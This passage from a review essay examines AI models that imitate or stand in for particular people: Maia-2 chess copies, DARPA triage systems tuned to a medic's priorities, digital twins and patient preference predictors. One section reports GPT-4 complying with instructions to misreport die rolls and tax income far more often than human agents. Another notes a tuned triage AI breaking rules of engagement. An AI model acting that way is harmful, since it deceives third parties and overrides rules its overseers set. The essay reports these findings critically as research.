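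Each test used a fixed list of known players, and finding one person among the millions on Lichess is harder. A player might also escape the 2022 study's method by changing openings on a second account. When the study split individual players' games as White by their first move, the two halves looked as different from each other as the games of two different people. However, results from the later parts of games suggest that changing openings would not always be enough.

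### Imitating a mistake without its cause

When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it may not detect what the player missed, or it may detect it and choose the bad move anyway. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated this using more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one.

The researchers first looked for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal activity. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this activity whether the concept is present on the board. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time, and the rating setting made almost no difference, so the information was present even at low settings.

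Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. It reached 80.0 percent even when the new layer was trained only on activity from the highest rating setting. A layer trained for one concept generally did not help with others, so the retraining had not simply produced a better player overall.

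Tang and colleagues had earlier found that some information in Maia-2 does vary with the rating setting, including how closely its internal activity tracks Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. The two results are compatible because the 172 concepts describe what is on the board now, whereas an overall evaluation depends partly on what could happen next. Jiao and colleagues did not test concepts that involve planning several moves ahead, and do not claim to have found the only way Maia-2 adapts to skill.

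A copy of the beginner who overlooks the checkmate on f7 could therefore play the same losing knight move even though its internal activity represents the threat. The copy would predict the beginner's move correctly, but a coach could not use its internal workings to find out what the beginner had failed to see.

### What most jobs lack

Human decisions are easier to copy in chess than in most other kinds of work. A chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, and the board shows everything the rules require the player to know. A doctor, by contrast, can order a test, wait, refer the patient or combine treatments, and may act on a worried look that is never recorded.

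Chess also provides many decisions per person. Even the 20 games that Maia4All uses contain about 800 moves, and Maia4All builds on a model already trained on 9.1 billion positions. By contrast, a specialist may see only a few dozen cases of a rare disease in a career. Players' ratings come from frequent wins and losses, whereas the result of a medical decision may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the doctor.

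Most work also has no equivalent of Stockfish, so a reference standard is much harder to come by.

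## Setting an AI to decide as a particular expert would

For some decisions, there is no reference standard that all competent experts would accept. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, had 25 physicians choose between two recommendations in each of 50 cases, for example on whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same recommendation. The researchers had picked cases with a reasonable argument on each side, so the result doesn't measure how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice.

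The researchers also gave each case to each of 12 language models ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases. Models were about as consistent on cases where the physicians disagreed as on the others. A hospital that relied on one model would therefore apply one set of priorities to every patient. Each doctor could instead have an AI that applies that doctor's own priorities.

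DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, announced the In the Moment program to develop this idea. Its main test case is medical triage, in which a medic decides which casualties to treat first. DARPA argued that such decisions often have no single right answer, and that two experienced leaders in the same situation may choose differently. According to Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, the program aims to build AI that can make such decisions itself, without human oversight. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system.

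An AI set to decide as a particular medic would is a copying agent, but its builders cannot train it the way the Maia team trained a chess model, because no medic has a record of thousands of comparable triage decisions. Instead, they describe the medic with a few numbers.

### Measuring how a medic decides

Each number measures a decision attribute, a lasting tendency that affects what a person chooses when every option has a cost. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested four:

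- **Merit focus** is the extent to which someone prioritizes patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is the extent to which someone prioritizes patients according to how closely they are associated with the person's own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is the extent to which someone puts their own safety first when triage may be dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is the extent to which someone prefers to look for more casualties rather than treat the ones already found.

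Researchers have not settled on a list of attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew on earlier research and interviews with triage experts, and its dataset covered six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion. Other teams in the program studied how much weight people give to the number of lives saved or to patients' later quality of life.

To measure an attribute, researchers write short scenarios that force a choice involving it. Each possible answer has a value on the attribute, and a person's answers to many scenarios form a profile. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 scenarios. They used about 12 per attribute in one experiment and 6 in the next, with statistical smoothing to make up for the missing data.

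That may be too few. Chandak and colleagues tried to infer how each physician weighed four values: the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. Even with 50 choices per physician, they could not distinguish the priorities of 14 of the 25 from equal weighting. Some of what looks like a medic's personal style could therefore be noise. However, McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to written scenarios predicted how they behaved in a virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties. They do not give effect sizes.

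### From a profile to a choice

The measured values become the AI's target. The simplest way to use a target is to describe it in the instructions to a language model and let the model decide. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for comparing AI decision-makers of this kind. In one of its scenarios, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. The model chose to treat the thief first when it had no target, but chose the other person when instructed to give weight to what patients morally deserve.

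Ravichandran and colleagues also tested four language models on triage scenarios with high and low targets. Without instructions about the target, the models chose the option that matched it about 50 percent of the time, as one would expect from a model that chooses the same option whether the target is high or low. With instructions, they chose the matching option 66 to 75 percent of the time.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper from the same company, Kitware, leaves the final choice to a simple calculation instead of the language model. The model is given the definition of an attribute, five similar scenarios with their scores, and the options in the new scenario. It writes a short justification and a score for each option. The calculation then selects the option whose scores are closest to the target. This reduces the influence of the model's own preferences,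 though they can still affect the scores. People can also inspect the scores and reuse them with a different target.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to military scenarios. In one, an army medic has two new patients: a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries, and an enemy soldier with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. The rules of engagement call for neutral treatment of Americans and non-Americans. The language model scored each choice for "ingroup bias", which is essentially the same attribute as affiliation focus. It gave 100 to treating the fellow soldier and 0 to treating the enemy.

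The researchers used a target of 90. The table adds a target of 10 for comparison.

| | Target of 90 | Target of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from target: treat the fellow soldier | 10 | 90 |
| Distance from target: treat the enemy soldier | 90 | 10 |
| Choice | Fellow soldier | Enemy soldier |

An alignment score then measures how well the AI's choices fit the target. With all values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is:

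alignment score = 1 − |average attribute value of the AI's choices − target|

The researchers calculate the score from values they assigned to the options in advance, here 100 for treating the fellow soldier and 10 for treating the enemy. With a target of 90, an AI that treats the fellow soldier scores 1 − |1.0 − 0.9| = 0.9. A baseline AI with no target treated the enemy soldier, citing the rules of engagement, and would score 0.2. Across all scenarios and targets, the new method improved the average alignment score by 31 percent compared with the baseline.

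Very different choices can have the same average, as when one AI alternates between options worth 0 and 100 and another always picks options worth 50. Cohn and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of a person's choices with the AI's, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

The triage example also shows a problem with the method, which represents indifference to an attribute as a preference for options that score low on it. A medic who simply ignored unit membership would look at the injuries, but the calculation doesn't take into account which patient is in more danger. With a target of 10, the AI treats the enemy soldier because that option has a low score, and it would do the same if his wound were minor.

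This can produce strange results when there are several attributes. Suppose a medic has an affiliation focus of 80 and a merit focus of 10, and the enemy soldier caused the attack. Treating the fellow soldier scores 100 on affiliation and 90 on merit, while treating the enemy scores 0 and 10. The method measures the straight-line distance between each pair of scores and the target:

- Fellow soldier: √((100 − 80)² + (90 − 10)²) ≈ 82
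- Enemy soldier: √((0 − 80)² + (10 − 10)²) = 80

The AI treats the enemy soldier, even though the medic favors their own unit and hardly cares about blame. Giving the attributes different weights, which *Steerable Pluralism* allows for, could prevent this. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a given decision, according to its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

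### Do medics trust an AI that shares their priorities?

McVay and colleagues tested this with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then selected the available AI targets that fit the participant best and worst. Participants saw decisions by an AI with each of these targets and by a baseline AI without one, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

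Trust rose with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI's target covered one attribute and 0.23 when it covered several. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but both correlations are weak. A straight-line relationship with alignment can account for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust, which is the square of the correlation (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The rest could come from many sources, such as some people giving higher ratings than others, or the details of the scenarios.

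Participants also had to choose which decision-maker they would rather delegate to, and they preferred the aligned AI to the baseline in 85 percent of these choices. This result looks much stronger than the previous one, but the two are compatible because most people can prefer the same AI even when each sees only a small advantage in it. Suppose four medics rate their trust in the baseline as 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and each rates the aligned AI half a point higher. All four prefer the aligned AI, but the correlation between alignment and trust is only about 0.22 because the ratings vary much more between medics than between the two AIs.

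The 85 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how strongly participants preferred the aligned AI. It also doesn't show that they would delegate to it in practice, because anyone who would rather have decided themselves still had to pick one of the two AIs.

Earlier experiments in the program had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and trust among 32 medics, nurses, physicians and paramedics. They then shortened the scenarios and added a numerical estimate of how severe each patient's injuries were. In the next experiment, alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about quality of life. After the researchers changed how they scored the attributes, alignment predicted trust for both. They made that change after seeing the weak result, so the new analysis doesn't independently confirm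 the effect. The study of 64 staff is more persuasive because it found the effect with different attributes.

Participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiments did not know whether a decision-maker was a human or an AI. This prevented their opinions of AI from affecting the ratings, but the results may not carry over to a medic who knows a machine will decide. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used a similar design in trials with British military medics in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, says participants learned that the "medic" was an AI only after the exercise. It reports no results.

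### Does similarity justify trust?

The program's argument is most convincing when all the options are acceptable. A medic at the scene of an explosion may have to choose between staying with a wounded patient and looking for others who may be worse off. If either choice is acceptable and the medic will have to answer for the result, it seems reasonable for an AI to choose as the medic would. An AI that wasn't set to match a particular person would still favor some priorities over others, but the medic would not have chosen them.

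But experts can also disagree because some of them are wrong, so disagreement alone does not show that every answer is acceptable. The psychiatrists in Armstrong's example, who expected suspicious patients to become violent, might well have trusted an AI that made the same mistake.

People also trust similar decision-makers when they lack the training to judge the decisions. Smith and colleagues gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, then showed them a decision-maker that made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Making the same choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 in one group of participants and 0.15 in the other, and one of these correlations was about as strong as the one among the military medical staff. Higher trust in an aligned AI is therefore weak evidence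 that the AI makes good decisions.

An AI can also share a person's priorities and still be incompetent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a decision to delegate should depend on how well the AI's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it. Trusting an AI with every possible problem requires a near-perfect match in values and complete trust in its beliefs. But for a particular kind of problem, it can be rational to delegate even to an AI with rather different values. For example, a medic might do better to rely on an AI that weighs personal safety differently but reliably detects internal bleeding than on one that shares the medic's priorities but misses the bleeding.

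Some of the attributes are also ethically contested, such as favoring one's own unit. The rules of engagement in the triage scenario above require neutral treatment. The baseline AI followed those rules, while the AI with a target of 90 broke them and earned a higher alignment score for doing so. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 is similarly strict, allowing only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment.

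Military doctors and medics have long faced this conflict between their duties to patients and to their own side, known as "dual loyalty". *Military healthcare ethics* cites the argument that they should keep the same professional ethics as their civilian colleagues. Merit focus raises a similar problem. In another scenario from Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, a bomber is bleeding massively from the abdomen and one of the victims has a less serious arm wound. An AI with a high target for merit treats the victim first. In both cases the patient bears the consequences of medical priorities they did not agree to.

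Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalized AI could amplify individual biases. Their example is an AI that gives low priority to patients with severe disabilities because its user cares strongly about quality of life. They say medical and military standards should limit what such systems can do. One way to apply this would be to first rule out options and attributes that the standards forbid, then use the medic's profile to choose among the remaining options. In the triage example, the AI would have to ignore affiliation and compare the patients' injuries. It could still use the medic's profile to decide whether to stay or search for more casualties.

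## Language-model stand-ins for a person, and the risks of delegation

The triage systems describe a medic with a few numbers, which may be enough to rank patients but not to answer a question nobody planned for. A language model can take in a much fuller record of a person, such as a long interview, and answer almost any question as that person might. This kind of copying agent is a stand-in, which researchers and companies often call a digital twin.

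### How to build a stand-in

The simplest way to make a language model stand in for a person is to put a record of that person into the model's context, the text it receives along with a question, and instruct it to imitate them. The record can be an interview transcript, survey answers or a list of past choices. This doesn't change the model itself. Another method, fine-tuning, continues the model's training on people's recorded answers.

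In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built stand-ins for 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on current issues. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behavior, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model and compared the model's answers with the person's first set.

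Park and colleagues estimate that the interview transcripts state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give the model a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining questions, the model relies on what it has learned about people in general. This may be why deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered the match rate on the survey only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

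### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

The first version of the paper used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Its answers matched the participants' on 68.85 percent of the survey questions. The participants' own answers two weeks later matched their first answers on 81.25 percent. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get what they call normalized accuracy:

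normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Dividing a stand-in's accuracy by its person's own consistency adjusts for how often that person's answers change. Suppose two stand-ins each match 72 percent of their person's answers. The first person repeats 90 percent of their own answers after two weeks, and the second repeats only 72 percent. The normalized accuracies are 72/90 = 0.80 and 72/72 = 1. The second stand-in predicts its person's answers as well as that person's own later answers do.

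A score of 0.85 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and it does not mean that 85 percent of the answers were right. Random guessing would match about 27 percent of the answers, which gives a score of 0.33. Stand-ins that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interviews added 0.14.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. The chess beginner who plays the losing knight move 70 percent of the time would repeat an earlier choice only 58 percent of the time. The copy that always plays the knight move matches the beginner 70 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.70/0.58, or about 1.21.

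Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper around a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They now report the raw match rates beside the participants' agreement with themselves, which is clearer. The last column of the table shows each rate divided by that agreement.

| What the model received | Match rate on the survey | Divided by self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
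| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| (Participants themselves, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The stand-ins were less accurate at predicting choices in games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, stand-ins given both the interview and the survey answers missed the person's choice by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for those given only demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. The participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21, so there was room to do better. The stand-ins leaned too far toward the choices that earn the most money.

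People who delegate to an AI want it to make choices with consequences, and the games resemble such choices more closely than the survey does. The survey results are therefore weak evidence that a stand-in would spend a person's money as the person would. After collecting the data, three of the authors cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

### Telling individuals apart

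A stand-in can be fairly accurate without capturing anything personal, because people agree about many things. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring by algorithm. They built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then gave the person and the twin the same new questions.

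The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. A second measure, calculated for each outcome, is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's across all participants.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
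| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point per person, but only the second shows which person feels less in control. A correlation of 0.20 is still too weak to predict most individuals' answers.

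Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, mainly because they calculated them across questions for each person. Most people give high answers to some of the same questions and low answers to others, so a stand-in that describes a typical person will do well on this measure. In the rewritten paper, stand-ins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 on five personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale. Predicting the average score for everyone would have produced the same error.

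The rewritten paper also includes a more direct test, which compares each stand-in's answers with those of its person and those of a generic stand-in given no personal information. Stand-ins given demographic facts matched the generic answer 75 percent of the time and their own person's answer 61 percent. Stand-ins given the interview and survey answers matched the generic answer 64 percent of the time and their own person's answer 73 percent. A rich record can therefore make a stand-in more like its person than like the generic model, at least on survey questions. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, however, the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to the person's.

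Better models probably do not explain the whole difference, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best setup reached a correlation of only 0.23. More likely, the difference arose because Park and colleagues' best stand-ins had the person's answers to other questions from the same survey, while the twins faced unfamiliar tasks. The poor results in the money games fit this explanation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested personality predictions, likewise found that many models stayed close to typical scores even when their average error was low.

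### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a person can no longer make decisions, someone else has to make them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a 26-year-old woman who survives a cardiac arrest with a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want treatment to continue.

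Under the usual ethical standard, substituted judgment, relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen. A copying agent has the same job, and relatives are not especially good at it. Researchers test them by asking a patient who can still decide what they would choose in a hypothetical illness, and separately asking a relative to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. Accuracy rarely exceeds 68 percent, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025).

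*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 60 pairs in which accuracy averaged 63 percent but ranged from 17 to 97 percent across scenarios. In another study on the list, relatives who had already discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate, so discussing those wishes beforehand may help as much as any software.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, then use a statistical model to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want.

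*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025) presented the first machine-learning version of a patient preference predictor. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent.

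Whether 70.6 percent is good depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 70 out of 100 patients want it, a predictor that always answers yes is right 70 times but wrong about all 30 who would refuse. A hospital would need to know how often a predictor recognizes the patients who would refuse, which overall accuracy does not show.

### The objection from autonomy

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal argued that a prediction from group statistics fails to respect the patient even when it is correct. In their view, doctors respect a patient's autonomy by acting on that patient's own values, and the choices of other people of the same age and religion are irrelevant.

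Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that a predictor could use the patient's own words. They propose fine-tuning a language model on material such as emails, health records and questionnaires, ideally with permission the patient gave in advance. They had not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype when the paper appeared in April 2026.

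Some critics object that such a model would not understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it is useful to know whether a patient wants treatment even if nobody knows why. A model could also point relatives to evidence they can check, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live if he couldn't communicate.

This reply works only if the model actually uses the personal record. The digital twins were given more than 500 answers from each person, but their responses were closer to those of twins given only demographic facts than to the person's own. A personalized predictor could likewise rely on group statistics while appearing to reflect the patient's own views. That would be worse than using statistics openly, because relatives might not notice.

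Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's files contain relevant evidence, relatives and doctors can read it themselves, with its context. If the files contain none, he argues, the model can at best offer group averages that sound personal. But many small pieces of evidence can together suggest an answer that no single document states. Park and colleagues estimate that interviews give a basis for inferring four survey answers in ten, which suggests that such cases are common, at least for ordinary attitudes. Whether this holds for decisions about life support is unknown.

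### When the record misleads

Drift toward the average most harms people with unusual views. The digital twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. In medicine, group averages can mislead in another way. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model could use that pattern to predict the wishes of a patient who does not share the mistrust.

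People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 percent changed unpredictably. A stand-in built from old emails would keep giving the old answer. One remedy, which Earp and colleagues credit to two of their commentators, is to have the model draft a person's written instructions in advance. The person can correct the draft while still able to decide, and could repeat this every few years.

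Simple copies keep a person's biases, but a language model may replace them with its own tendencies when a decision is unlike anything in the record. When questions had objectively correct answers, the digital twins tended to answer them all correctly, even though the people they copied did not. Peng and colleagues also tested whether the twins stick with a preselected option, as people often do. The twins strongly favored the preselected option in a well-known experiment, which may have been in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed one.

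Chess offers a cleaner test of how well a model of a person handles new situations. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built models of eight elite players without using any of the games they had played against each other. The models then played each other, and Hanna compared their games with 1,609 real games between the same players. One method mainly improved the match in wins, draws and losses, while another mainly improved it in openings. Even with complete records and fixed rules, each model captured only part of how its player behaves against a new opponent.

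An AI delegate can sometimes serve a person better by departing from how that person behaves. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied systems that assign people to places, such as students to schools, according to the preferences they report. Language models reported their assigned preferences truthfully far more often than people do. Under some of these systems, nobody can gain by misreporting, but people often try anyway. In those cases, a delegate that reports truthfully would serve the person better than a faithful copy, which would repeat the mistake.

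### Do people cheat more through a machine?

The person who delegates may also behave differently because a machine will carry out the task. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

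The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95 percent of them were honest. Others wrote a rule telling a machine what to report for each number, and about 75 percent asked for honest reports. A third group picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine, and about half picked the honest set. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

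Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have looked honest about 14 percent of the time. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. That is more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial, about twice what random choice would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly.

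Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial and the example data make cheating easier because people never have to state what they want the machine to do. The training condition, in which people chose the example data, is the closest to building a copy of a person. Nearly everyone who reported for themselves was honest, so a machine trained on those reports would have been honest in most cases. But when people could choose the training data, about half chose dishonest examples. Someone who selects the records used to train their own stand-in could also end up with one that is less honest than they are.

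The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for machines. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied 42 percent of the time, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions, while GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, humans complied 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 61 percent.

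All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may refuse more often or less often. This does not affect the results for the dial and the training data, because those conditions used simple programs. The warning that helped most was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly prohibited misreporting the die. A general reminder about honesty helped less, but a builder would have to write a specific prohibition for every kind of task.

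### Who answers for the choice

Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. A person who turned the dial toward profit can say they never asked for false reports, and the company that built the machine can say it did not choose the setting. Köbis and colleagues therefore advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and they want people to always be able to do the task themselves. In the language experiments, 74 percent of participants said they would prefer to do so in future. Explicit rules also leave a record of what the person requested.

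A stand-in can act without any instruction for the case at hand. Even if it correctly predicts that a person would sign a contract, the person has not agreed to that contract. At most, they have agreed to let the stand-in make decisions of that kind, so the scope of that agreement matters a great deal. For example, permission to accept meeting invitations does not cover accepting a job.

In medicine, the people who make decisions for patients, called surrogates, seem to want to keep that responsibility. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates. Twenty-one supported using tools that predict a patient's preferences, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests and had not tried to predict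 the patient's choice. Some interviewees also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. Earp and colleagues likewise want the prediction to be one source of information for relatives and doctors.

People may not reserve risky actions for themselves unless told to. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students managed a website, and 50 of them could use an AI assistant. The tasks ranged from reading posts to deleting users. There was no significant link between the type of action and how much students used the assistant, while differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use. The students had little to lose if a deletion went wrong, so they might be more careful with their own data. Still, a builder who wants a person to approve every irreversible action should make the system ask for that approval.

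## Recognizing and predicting human mistakes

Builders of a flagging agent can choose among several standards for telling mistakes from sound decisions, but each fails in some cases.

### Choosing a reference standard

The most reliable standard for identifying mistakes is an exact solution. Programmers have solved every chess position with only a few pieces left by working backward from finished games. The resulting table, called a tablebase, lists whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

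Most real problems have no exact solution, and neither do most chess positions. Even an exact solution can miss differences that matter. The tablebase rates two moves the same if both keep a draw, although one may set the opponent a difficult problem and so give the player a better chance of winning.

For other positions, researchers use a stronger solver, such as a chess engine. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated this chance from Stockfish's evaluation of the position and from how often people had won from positions with the same evaluation. This method covers the whole game but is less certain. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, so a person who plays the lower-ranked move hasn't clearly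 made a mistake. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since a move that lowers the chance of winning by 9 points is hardly better than one that lowers it by 11.

Outside games, the obvious way to judge a decision is by its outcome. Outcomes are more informative about groups of similar decisions than about single cases, because a good decision can turn out badly. A doctor who sends home a patient with a one in a thousand chance of a heart attack may have decided correctly even if the patient then has one. The outcome of the option not taken is also usually unknown.

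If outcomes are missing or take too long, experts can review the decisions, as they did in the Kenyan clinics, or builders can compare the decisions with a written guideline. But experts may share a bias, and the physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study often disagreed about difficult cases. A guideline may be out of date or not fit an unusual patient.

The question reviewers answer also affects the AI's judgments. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against training an AI on factual labels and then using it to judge whether someone broke a rule. For example, a reviewer asked whether a doctor was careless might excuse the lack of an allergy check in the notes because the patient arrived unconscious and close to death. An AI trained on labels that record only whether the notes mention a check would flag the doctor anyway.

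### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions illustrate the problem of missing outcomes. A judge in New York City decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based partly on whether the defendant is likely to return to court. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have returned. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes (the "labels" that a learning system needs) exist only for the cases that someone selected, in this case the released defendants.

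Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 7 of those 70 fail to appear in court. An algorithm would also release 70, but it would detain 10 people the judge released and release 10 people the judge detained. Four of the first 10 failed to appear, and the algorithm would have prevented those failures. Nobody knows whether the other 10 would have appeared, because the judge detained them. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 3 failures, if all of them would have appeared, to 13, if none would have, so it could be much better or much worse than the judge.

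Detained defendants may be riskier than released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have detained them for something that happened in the courtroom, such as a remark about leaving town. If so, an algorithm that fills the gap by assuming both groups would have behaved alike will flag mistakes where there are none.

The same problem arises in lending. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while consulting for a small-loan company, which had repayment data only for the loans its officers had approved. He also explains how a randomized trial can solve part of the problem. Suppose 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to judges who receive AI advice and 1,000 to judges who do not. Random assignment makes the number of defendants who would appear in court if released about equal in the two groups. So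 if the judges with advice release 30 more people who then appear, they must also detain about 30 fewer people who would have appeared. The trial can therefore measure how the advice changed the number of unnecessary detentions, but not how many there were. For an AI that decides alone, the trial gives only a range of possible results.

### Lenient judges as a source of evidence

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences between judges instead of an experiment. New York courts assign cases roughly at random among judges working the same courtroom and shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records include outcomes for many people a strict judge would have detained.

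For example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. An algorithm can take the lenient judge's 90 releases and select the 10 with the highest predicted risk to detain. Because all 90 were actually released, the court knows how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear. If 8 of them did and 12 of the strict judge's 80 did, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing the additional people to detain.

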